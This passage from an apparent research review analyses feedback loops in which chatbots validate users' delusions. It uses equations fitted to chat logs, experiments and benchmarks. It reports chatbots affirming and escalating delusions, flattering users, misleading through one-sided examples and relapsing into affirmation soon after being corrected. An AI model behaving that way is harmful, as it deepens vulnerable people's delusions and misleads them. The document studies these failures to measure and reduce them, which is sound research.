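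These errors may not be random, because the labelling model saw the three preceding messages along with the one it was judging. It needed that context to tell, for example, that "Yes, exactly, go on" endorses a delusion when it follows a chatbot's claim that it has awakened, but not when it follows a recipe. The same context could also lead the model to label an ambiguous message as delusional because the one before was. Random errors would mostly make influence between messages look weaker than it is, whereas this kind could create a link between the two speakers that exists only in the labels.

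This matters most for influence between the speakers, which fades within a turn or two and so falls almost entirely inside the three-message window. The researchers could check for this problem by relabelling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies hidden. That would remove some genuine endorsements as well as the spurious ones, so the true effect would probably lie between the estimates from the two sets of labels.

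### How strong the influences are and how long they last

The table gives the average estimates for the four pathways. Half-life is the number of turns the receiving speaker takes before the influence falls by half. We calculated the last two columns from the estimates, in log-odds.

| Pathway | β | Half-life | Effect of one delusional message on the next turn | Effect of an unbroken stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
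| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.8 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer influence on users. The β coefficients, 2.57 for the user's influence and 1.27 for the chatbot's, measure strength before any decay. The equation applies one turn's decay before a message can affect anything, so only 23 per cent of the user's influence is left when the chatbot replies. As a result, a delusional message from either side shifts the other's next message by about the same amount on average. The conclusion about duration is better supported, since the chatbot's influence is larger than the user's from the second turn onwards.

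The figures for the user's effect on the chatbot are the least reliable in the table. The standard deviation between people is 3.77, which is larger than the average effect. Taken literally, this means that for about a quarter of people, a delusional message from the user makes the chatbot less likely to endorse a delusion. That share seems too high, since the chatbots rarely challenge anyone in the logs, though a few may have pushed back in this way.

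The last column shows what happens if the source endorses a delusion in every message for a long time. The contributions that remain from all the earlier messages add up to

β·(e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ) + …) = β/(e^λ − 1)

For the chatbot's influence on itself, this comes to 4.0. Adding the baseline of −2.56 gives 1.44, which is a probability of 81 per cent. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion in a long run of messages will therefore probably do so again, even if the user has endorsed nothing. An unbroken run of the user's own delusional messages raises her probability of writing another from about 5 to 53 per cent. An unbroken run from the chatbot raises it only to 12 per cent directly, or to 21 per cent if we include the effect on her of the extra delusional messages she then writes.

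In the real conversations, the chatbot's self-influence was again the strongest pathway, adding 1.08 log-odds when averaged over all messages. The user's self-influence added 0.39, the chatbot's influence on the user 0.38, and the user's influence on the chatbot 0.25. The chatbot's self-influence also stayed high the longest. A high value still predicted a raised value 17 messages later, compared with five to nine messages for the other pathways.

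Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. Developers usually test a chatbot by having a simulated user say something delusional and judging the reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should also test whether the chatbot can recover after giving a bad reply, since some bad replies will get through any safeguard. This conclusion seems right even if the estimate is too high.

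The estimate of self-influence may well be too high, because self-influence is the pathway most easily confused with the effect of a shared topic. A topic lasts for many messages, and of the four pathways, only the two kinds of self-influence fade slowly enough to resemble it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking a real conversation, replacing the chatbot's past endorsements with neutral replies on the same topic, and comparing the next reply generated from each version. This needs no human participants, so it avoids the ethical problems of trying to make somebody delusional.

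### Does the average conversation run away?

Mehta and colleagues estimate the parameters but don't work out where the system settles. We did this with a mean-field approximation, which replaces the individual messages with the average rate at which each speaker endorses a delusion. Let U be the user's rate and C the chatbot's, and suppose that the two take turns. At a fixed point,

log-odds of U = −2.87 + 0.92·C + 3.00·U

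log-odds of C = −2.56 + 0.76·U + 4.00·C

With the average parameters, the model has one fixed point, which is stable. There, the user endorses a delusion in about 7 per cent of her messages and the chatbot in about 11 per cent. Without any influence from earlier messages, the rates would be about 5 and 7 per cent. The loop therefore amplifies the endorsement of delusions in the average conversation, but doesn't run away. The estimate of the user's influence on the chatbot is uncertain, but doubling it raises only the chatbot's rate, from 11 to 12 per cent.

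Most of this modest amplification comes from each speaker's influence on themselves. Removing both pathways between the speakers lowers the rates only to about 6 and 10.5 per cent. In terms of loop gain, the product of the two couplings is roughly a hundredth of the value required for runaway amplification at this point.

People differ a good deal, however, and the paper gives a standard deviation for each of the four coefficients and the two baselines. We raised all six together by the same fraction of their standard deviations:

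| Increase in all six values | User settles at | Chatbot settles at | User without the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 12% or 44% | 21% or 86% | 9% |
| Half a standard deviation | 89% | 97% | 14% |
| One standard deviation | 98% | 99% | 89% |

With an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation, the system is bistable, so the same user and chatbot could settle at either pair of rates. An increase of half a standard deviation, which is still fairly small, leaves only the high state.

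The last column shows how much the chatbot matters to the user in each case. In the average case it hardly matters. At half a standard deviation it is decisive, because without it the user would endorse delusions in only 14 per cent of her messages. At one standard deviation she would reach 89 per cent without it. If the estimates were causal, the loop would do most of its harm to people in the middle, who are vulnerable enough for the chatbot to lead them to endorse delusions often, but not so vulnerable that they would do so without it.

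The chatbot can also escalate while the user does not. If we raise only the chatbot's baseline by one standard deviation, it settles at 85 per cent while the user stays at 17 per cent. Such a transcript would look alarming, but the chatbot would have made most of the delusional statements in it.

These figures are better treated as an illustration than as a forecast. The model treats the six values as independent, so only about one person in 60,000 would be at least one standard deviation above average on all of them. Nobody knows whether high values occur together, although it seems plausible that someone with a high baseline would also be more easily influenced. The standard deviations also come from only 19 people.

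The approximation also works best when many messages contribute to each total, but here the totals mostly reflect the last few messages. Chance can therefore move a conversation out of either the low or the high state. Half of the conversations in the logs contain 14 messages or fewer, and many would have ended before settling into either state.

The real rates were 15.3 and 28.6 per cent, more than double the ones we calculated for the average case. Differences between people probably explain much of the gap, because someone well above average raises the total number of delusional messages far more than someone well below average lowers it, and a few heavy users dominate the total.

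### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

The comparison between chatbots and older media favours the one-directional model. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard "AI psychosis" as a new presentation of a familiar illness, because people with psychosis have always drawn on the technology of their time. Mehta and colleagues also support this view, noting that contradicting a patient's delusion is known to be an ineffective treatment, so a chatbot that disagreed might not have changed the outcome.

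Carlbring and Andersson argue against treating the illness as new, but they accept that a chatbot's interactivity may change the risk. Unlike a book or a film, a chatbot can reply, so it may more easily collude with a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues also cite *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) for the possibility that users drive the delusions themselves. That paper is a case report of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, and it leaves open to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones made worse. The patient had no history of psychosis but did have several risk factors, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A single case can't show what would have happened to her without the chatbot, so it is compatible with both accounts.

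Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of about 216,000 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that made a psychosis worse. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had set off new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. In another six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion.

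This fits the idea that chatbots mostly make an existing problem worse. But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who used chatbots without apparent harm. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. An illness that was going to develop anyway would produce the same pattern, and its early stage might itself lead people to spend more time with a chatbot.

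The records can't show whether the chatbot made any difference, because the researchers included a patient in this group only if the notes already described the chatbot use as making the psychosis worse. Doctors may also miss cases or disagree about them. The notes give a diagnosis and a history, but the researchers had no logs of these patients' conversations. The studies of chat logs have the conversations but no diagnoses.

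*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* takes a middle position by applying the stress-vulnerability model to chatbots. In this model, a person has some predisposition to psychosis, and the chatbot is a source of stress that acts on it. The equations can represent the predisposition in the user's baseline and the chatbot's effect in the coupling. In our example calculation, both accounts are right about different people, since the chatbot was decisive for one user and nearly irrelevant for another who was more vulnerable.

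Asking only whether the delusion would have appeared may also be too narrow. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Peters and colleagues in which 11 per cent of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient with psychotic symptoms. The patients differed from the healthy adults in how preoccupied they were with the ideas, how strongly they believed them and how much the ideas distressed them. A chatbot could therefore harm someone without changing the content of her strange idea, by keeping her occupied with it for twelve hours a day.

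The large χ² is evidence against the strictest form of the rival account, in which the chatbot's messages have no relation to what the user writes next once we account for her own past messages. It is much weaker evidence against the version that matters to a patient or a court, which concerns the course of a delusion over weeks or months. The chatbot's direct influence on the user has a half-life of less than one turn. A reply could easily affect the wording of her next two messages without changing what she believes a month later. It could also change her belief for good, which would look like a high baseline in a model that assumes influence fades.

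## Experiments on each half of the loop

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's replies change users' beliefs by randomly assigning how the chatbot behaves. Chat logs can't show this, because a reply may precede a change in belief without causing it. Researchers can also test the loop's two links separately, asking whether validation makes people more certain and whether more certain users get more validation. Experiments with human participants address the first link, while most of the evidence on the second comes from chatbots replying to simulated users or old transcripts.

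### A rational account of rising certainty

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths model a Bayesian user with several hypotheses about how something works. She picks one at random, in proportion to how likely she thinks each is, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws its example from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. She treats that example as a fair sample of the real world and updates her beliefs.

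Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis never changes. The examples arrive in exactly the mix that each user expects from her beliefs, so they can't change the average. Individual users still become more certain. If 100 users each start out thinking a yes-or-no claim is 60 per cent likely, we calculate that about 60 of them end up nearly certain that it is true and about 40 nearly certain that it is false, whatever the truth is.

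This chatbot is milder than the fabricating one simulated by Chandra and colleagues, which always gives the report that most supports the user's view. When we put the milder chatbot into their simulation, we found that a tipping point exists only if the sycophancy rate is above 1/2, compared with 1/6 for the fabricating chatbot. The 1/2 threshold doesn't depend on how informative the headlines are. So how a chatbot chooses its supporting examples can matter as much as how often it is sycophantic.

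### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each person saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

The game had three rounds. In each one, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The second and third rounds began with a new sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose instructions varied at random between groups:

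| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident and rarely found the rule, much like those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. This matches the prediction that people would grow more certain without making progress. Every confirming sequence also satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot misled people without stating anything false, as the factual sycophant did in the Bayesian simulation.

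The large drop in the first row is weaker evidence about validation than it looks. That group saw sequences such as 40-8-22, which disproves "numbers that go up by two", so they lost confidence because they saw their guess fail. A fairer baseline would be people who rated their guess again without seeing anything new, but the experiment had no such group. The remaining evidence is the rise of 5.4 points in the ordinary group. By our calculation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

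A fifth group had a chatbot told to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically. This group found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time, no worse than the group with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than flattery.

### Opinions and quarrels

Two studies from 2025 looked at views people care about more than a rule about even numbers. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, according to the summary by Batista and Griffiths. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people and found that a sycophantic chatbot made participants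 more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Both results suggest that the first link exists, but they depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues compared it with a chatbot instructed to be the opposite of sycophantic. If one chatbot raises conviction and the other lowers it, we can't tell from the gap between them how much each contributed, or how either compares with no chatbot. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models on attitudes to four polarised political issues. Attitudes sometimes shifted when the researchers made a model explicitly sycophantic or explicitly the reverse.

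### Advice that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result goes against the feedback-loop model. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what the stock market would do. For each decision, participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or, for comparison, made their final choice without a chatbot.

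The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it was flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. The effect was significant in 10 tasks, and a significant opposite effect appeared in only one. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

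The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 points, compared with 29 for the less sycophantic one, and it moderated people's choices significantly less. But it didn't leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the replies outweighed the flattery. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a right answer, which supports their view. Averaging models offer a compatible explanation. A reply that agrees with the user but also mentions the other side is milder than her own view, so averaging the two makes her view less extreme. In the number game, the chatbot only supplied more sequences, and if these all fit her guess, they could not moderate it.

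Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer and 0.12 in the others. A researcher who asked only about confidence might have concluded that the chatbot was amplifying their beliefs, but participants had become surer of more moderate choices. In the loop models, conviction means belief in a particular claim, so general confidence is a poor measure of it.

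The experiment tests the ordinary case fairly well but provides little evidence about the extreme one. Each participant had one short conversation about each decision, and none of the tasks was like discussing a private theory that the user had developed over weeks. People deciding how to split a sum of money also have less reason to protect their first opinion than someone who has told their family about a discovery.

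### One exposure or many

A loop needs repeated exchanges, but most of these experiments had few. Participants in the number game saw two sequences from the chatbot between their first and last ratings. Rathje and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect of a single conversation or reply on a given question.

In one task from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot, psychologists at University College London, asked people to judge whether a group of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad. An algorithm trained on slightly biased human answers exaggerated the bias. When new participants saw the algorithm's answers over many trials, their own answers became more biased too.

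This is good evidence that small influences from a machine can accumulate. However, the algorithm learned from one group and influenced another, and it did not adapt to the person using it. The participants moved towards a fixed biased source, which ordinary averaging can explain. The experiment is closer to the slow loop through training than to a chatbot that validates each user's latest message.

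### Do people discount flattery?

If users recognise sycophancy and ignore it, the first link weakens. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. Others had pretended to be someone else, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini. Users also wrote instructions to make ChatGPT more critical.

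These users had worked out for themselves roughly the checks recommended in work on the echo models. But people who complain about flattery on a forum have already noticed it, so we can learn little from them about those who haven't. Noticing it may not be enough, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in the chatbot's effect between participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI and those who didn't. Some posters want the affirmation, often because they are isolated or dealing with trauma, and Noshin and colleagues argue that it can help them.

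Flattery may become less attractive past a certain point. Participants in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but Rathje and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Both findings can be true if people like agreement up to about the level that current chatbots provide. In that case, the slower loop, in which user approval makes chatbots more sycophantic, would level off.

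### Do surer users get more validation?

The most direct test of the second link would give a chatbot the same false claim with different degrees of certainty, from "I wonder whether" to "I'm certain that", and keep the rest of the conversation the same. The available benchmarks vary related factors instead.

SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, varies whether the user seems open to disagreement. Users who are closed to disagreement are often sure of their beliefs, although someone can be certain and still welcome an argument. In human preference data, the researchers found that raters favoured agreeable replies more strongly in conversations with less open users. A chatbot trained on such preferences could learn to agree most with the users least open to disagreement. This would create the second link, but the finding is evidence about raters, not chatbots'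 behaviour. The researchers also collected only one reply to each prepared message, so SycoDrift can't show a chatbot's replies changing as a user becomes less open to disagreement.

*CoMPASS* varies whether a simulated user escalates over a whole conversation. The escalating user becomes more attached to the chatbot, more dependent on it or more inclined to treat it as a person, while a control user with the same personality does not. Six of the eight chatbots reinforced the attachment significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways at once. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to an experimental test of the second link, although it concerns a relationship rather than a false claim.

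The size of the effect is uncertain. Two language models scored the 800 transcripts and ranked the chatbots similarly, but their scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. Part of the difference from the control may also arise because a user who never professes love gives the chatbot no declaration to accept or refuse.

Some experiments use repeated pressure as another stand-in for the user's conviction. SYCON Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues, measures how many turns of pressure it takes before a model abandons its position and how often it changes sides. In other multi-turn tests, described in the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. In the loop equations, validation rises smoothly with the user's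 conviction, so a model that oscillates would need a different equation.

### Chatbots that become firmer

Some chatbots seem to push back more as a delusion develops. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on a simulated user called Lee, who begins with harmless curiosity and comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the researchers sent each chatbot the same worrying messages with none, part or all of the earlier conversation.

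The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*, a Russian news report, lists a full history of 116 messages and 16 test messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave more dangerous replies as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave less dangerous ones and tried harder to bring Lee back to reality.

In the two-equation model of the loop, the first three chatbots would have a positive k_c (the chatbot's response to the user's conviction). The other two would have a negative k_c, which damps the loop as long as the user still listens to the chatbot. This contrast is probably the best evidence that the loop isn't inevitable with chatbots.

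The three riskier chatbots also differed in how they agreed with Lee. GPT-4o mostly confirmed Lee's beliefs, while Grok added to them. Only Grok's behaviour clearly resembles the inflated replies that raise conviction under plain averaging. Gemini accepted the simulation but used its supposed rules to talk Lee out of dangerous acts. Gemini's replies might score fairly well on a measure of harmful advice, although they leave the belief intact.

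Over the course of the history, Lee became more convinced as validating replies accumulated. If a chatbot then validates Lee again, it could be responding to Lee's conviction (k_c in the equations) or continuing the pattern of the earlier replies (the chatbot's self-influence, s_c). Adding or removing the whole history changes both influences at once.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real conversations. They gave chatbots 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had shown delusional thinking and scored what each chatbot wrote next. Longer histories produced substantially more harmful replies, but they combine the same two factors, so this test doesn't separate the two either.

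### Corrections that fade

An informal set of experiments comes closer to isolating self-influence. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) intervened in conversations where simulated users made delusional claims over many turns. One intervention at the fourth turn told the chatbot to be honest. Another told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and a third asked it to assess its own behaviour. The chatbots explicitly pushed back after all three, but they affirmed the claims again within a few turns of the simulated user returning to them.

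The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so their earlier affirmation was not due to ignorance. Something in the conversation must have suppressed the criticism. Luthra tested two possible causes, but neither changing the user's claimed seniority nor removing the emotional and existential content had a clear effect.

Luthra's preferred explanation is that the chatbot builds on its own earlier validating replies, so a brief correction can't outweigh them. This self-influence was also the strongest influence in the estimates from donated chat logs, and it is encouraging that two very different methods agree. But Luthra did not test the explanation by replacing the earlier validating replies with neutral ones. Without that test, the user's persistence could explain the relapse just as well, because the chatbots relapsed after the user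 resumed the claims.

Luthra used small samples and ran most of the interventions on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The findings about seniority and emotional content come from a few conversations with a single model, so any null result among them is weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter. The relapse after correction is a more reliable finding because it also appeared in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

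If the relapse is general, one good correction in a one-off test doesn't show that the loop has stopped. A chatbot that rejects a delusion in its first reply may still accept it by the tenth.

### Users written to escalate

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk and repeat the same conversation with many models. They are limited because their designers decide in advance how they will behave.

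In Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, one language model plays a user and the tested model replies for 20 turns. Its 30 opening prompts cover subjects such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness, and GPT-5 grades every reply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, uses much of the same software for its audit. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, plays a user with a "seeker" personality in 14 scenarios, and human graders also score each of ChatGPT's replies.

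*CoMPASS* gives its simulated users more explicit instructions, telling them that they have a deep psychological need to escalate and should keep going even if the chatbot pushes back. This is sensible for testing how the chatbot handles pressure. But if such a user becomes steadily more attached, the transcript doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because the user would have escalated anyway.

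The script replaces the user's half of the loop in the equations, so the experiment can estimate how y, the chatbot's tendency to validate, responds to x, the user's conviction, but not how x responds to y. The transcript could therefore show a spiral even if the chatbot had no influence on people.

The script can distort the chatbot's half too. A *CoMPASS* conversation ends early if the chatbot refuses so firmly that further escalation would be implausible. Conversations with firm refusals therefore tend to be missing from later turns, and an average over those turns would make chatbots look more compliant than they are. Real people may also stop, change the subject or just type "yes" repeatedly, whereas a simulated user who writes articulate paragraphs gives the chatbot much more to respond to.

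Replaying real transcripts, as Moore and colleagues do, avoids invented users, but the earlier replies come from whatever chatbot the person was using, and the tested chatbot might never have written them. Lee's history has the same problem, since at most one of the five chatbots could have written it. These tests measure whether a chatbot can recover from a bad conversation, but not how often it would start one. The person in a replayed transcript also can't react to the new reply.

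### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the public chat website and found about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn in GPT-4o. They counted instances of sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, weighting each by its strength. GPT-5 still showed substantial amounts of these behaviours.

The same audit gives reasons not to treat any such number as fixed. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface that researchers normally use as it did on the website. When the researchers retested one programming interface two months later, the result reversed completely. Some of this variation may be chance, because they ran only one 20-turn conversation per scenario and version. Still, a value of k_c estimated through one interface could be badly wrong for the other.

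Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception, six had expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained in the fitted trend. Models now rarely abandon a correct answer because the user challenges it, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has become stronger.

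This split matters for spirals because a user's new theory about numbers, unlike a textbook question, has no established correct answer for the chatbot to defend. Whether the chatbot calls the theory brilliant may have more to do with its tendency to praise than with its factual accuracy. Getting chatbots to give in less often on facts may therefore do little for someone like Allan Brooks.

Other comparisons show no steady improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 more models and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Moore and colleagues report that newer and larger models don't consistently do better on the delusional transcripts. The large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 seems specific to those two products, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

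### What this fixes in the equations

We can use the experiments to estimate roughly how much one reply affects a user. The average confidence rating at the start of the number game was at least 57, because one group's average later fell by that much. If we assume it started between 60 and 80, the rises in confidence correspond to 0.1 to 0.2 log-odds per reply from the ordinary chatbot, and 0.2 to 0.4 from the one told to confirm guesses. This calculation is ours, and it is crude because it treats every user as average. It suggests that the 0.405 per reply in the Bayesian simulation is at the high end for an ordinary chatbot, but not absurd.

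These figures can't be used for the echo credit w, which is the weight a user gives her own view when the chatbot repeats it, as a fraction of the view's full strength. The participants received new sequences that happened to fit their guesses, whereas an echo contains nothing new. None of the experiments here measured how people respond when their own claims come back in different words.

The evidence constrains the sign of k_c, the chatbot's response to conviction, better than its size. k_c appears to be positive for some models and negative for others, unless self-influence explains the whole pattern. Its size remains unknown because graders score replies for harm or agreeableness, and nobody has established how those scores relate to log-odds. Luthra's relapses suggest that s_c is large in the models tested, but they don't give it a value.

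The data still don't determine how fast belief fades without the chatbot. Half of the people in the number game finished within 5.4 minutes, which is too short to detect a drift over days. The data also don't determine the level at which additional validation stops having more effect, since two chatbot replies are too few to show the effect leveling off.

We don't think multiplying an estimate for people by an estimate for chatbots would give the loop gain of any real conversation. The people in these experiments were guessing number rules, while the chatbots were answering scripted users with delusions. A person may respond very differently to praise for a theory they have spent weeks on.

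## Applying the equations to two sycophantic models

Replacing the user with a second chatbot lets researchers measure both halves of the loop on the same kind of system without putting a person at risk. Each model's reply becomes the other's next input, and a second copy of the chatbot's equation replaces the user's. Most of the terms still have some meaning, but a few describe things that only a person has.

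### What happens to each term

| Term | With a user | With a second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | How sure she is of the claim | How likely the model is to endorse the claim, given the conversation so far |
| Response to the partner | How far a reply moves her | How far the partner's message shifts the model's output |
| Self-influence | Her commitment to what she has already said | The model's earlier replies, which are part of its input |
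| Fading | Forgetting, boredom, other people | Older messages lose influence as new ones arrive |
| Flattery gain | Her liking for praise | No clear meaning |
| Honest evidence | Facts that the chatbot looks up | None, unless one of the models can search |

Self-influence carries over best to a conversation between two models. Chat software labels each message in a model's input with a role, normally "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model's own replies. When two models talk, the software would usually label the partner's messages "user" in each model's input.

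In tests on small models, a message had more influence when it was labelled as the model's own. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, arguments for wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. It switched to the wrong answer 76 per cent of the time when the arguments came in the user's role, and 98 per cent when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier replies. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, relabelled a partner's message as the model's own without changing the text. In the three small models they tested, this raised the log-odds of the message's answer over the model's previous answer by 0.75 to 1.30.

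The flattery gain is the term that applies least well to a pair of chatbots. If the two are identical, the obvious replacement for the product of echo gain and flattery gain in the equation of Ghosh and colleagues is the echo gain squared. Neither model needs to enjoy praise or to have learned to please people. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested base models, which have learned only to predict text, and found that they gave in at least as often as the finished versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

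### Agreement and opposition

For two identical partners, the saturating model becomes

x′ = −x + s·tanh(x) + k·tanh(y)

y′ = −y + s·tanh(y) + k·tanh(x)

where s is self-influence and k is the partner's influence. Any pair of positions consists of a shared lean, m = (x + y)/2, and a gap, d = (x − y)/2. Adding and subtracting the two equations near neutral gives

m′ = (k + s − 1)·m

d′ = (s − k − 1)·d

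Mathematicians call these two patterns modes. Validation means k is positive, so it speeds up both the growth of the shared lean and the decay of the gap. Suppose k is 1.5, s is 0, and the models start at 0.2 and −0.1. Their shared lean starts at 0.05 and the gap at 0.15. By our calculation, after two units of time the shared lean has grown to about 0.14 and the gap has shrunk to 0.001. The second model's lean has changed from negative to positive, and both models continue towards 1.29.

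Equal partners end up on the side of whichever leaned more strongly at the start because the sum x + y never changes sign. The opposition mode can persist only if s exceeds 1 + k, so that each model responds far more to itself than to its partner, or if k is negative, so that each moves away from the other's position.

Agreement can also grow when the claim is true. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), on debates between language models, points out that sycophancy may help a model adopt another model's correct answer.

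Measurements support the claim about opposition better than the claim about growth. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) gave five frontier models a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far their own opinions followed. The models moved by 0.15 to 0.43 points for each point of change in the neighbour's opinion, and none moved away from a hostile neighbour. But plain averaging, which doesn't amplify opinions, also predicts a slope between 0 and 1.

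The saturating model assumes an S-shaped response, which AI agents showed in a different task. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of identical agents choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. For nine of ten models, the chance of choosing the first option followed ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the group's average opinion, from −1 to +1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. A shared preference sustains itself only if β exceeds 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) derives the same threshold and shows that it doesn't depend on group size.

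The format of the answers may explain the difference. Yang's models could move part of the way towards a neighbour, while De Marzo's had to pick a side, so a slight preference appeared to the other agents as a full vote. Conversation probably falls between these two formats. A model only slightly more likely than not to endorse a claim may still endorse it emphatically.

### Updating without learning

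In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the Bayesian user revises her odds after each reply and keeps the result. A chatbot's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation, but the text it reads before each reply does. We can still say it updates, in the sense that a claim in that text changes the probability of its next answer.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show that this kind of updating responds to apparent evidence. They tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions with false claims added. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when its source was described as having a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

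This looks roughly Bayesian, but the updated belief exists only as long as the transcript does.

The simulation assumes that statements are random draws from belief. This suits a chatbot better than a person, because language models normally generate text by random draws. A model with a 90 per cent chance of endorsing a claim will fail to endorse it about one time in ten.

In the simulation, the user has the belief and the chatbot has the headlines. Two chatbots would each have to voice a view and choose a reply in the same message, and the simulation has no rule for that. Without a search tool, they also have no headlines, so any amount of sycophancy creates a tipping point at 50 per cent, as it does with a user's private theory.

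### The fitted equation on both sides

We can make a more specific calculation with the equation that Mehta and colleagues fitted to donated chat logs. The estimates discussed earlier come from a version of their paper that puts the average strength of the user's influence on the chatbot at 2.57. Here we use the estimates from another version, which puts it at 5.68, with a confidence interval from 4.35 to 7.01, because this agrees better with the paper's description of all four influences as significant.

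With these estimates, an unbroken run of endorsements from the partner adds 1.61 to a chatbot's log-odds of endorsing a delusion, and an unbroken run of its own adds 4.03. If two such chatbots each endorse the delusion in a share p of their messages, the mean-field approximation gives

p = σ(−2.57 + 5.64p)

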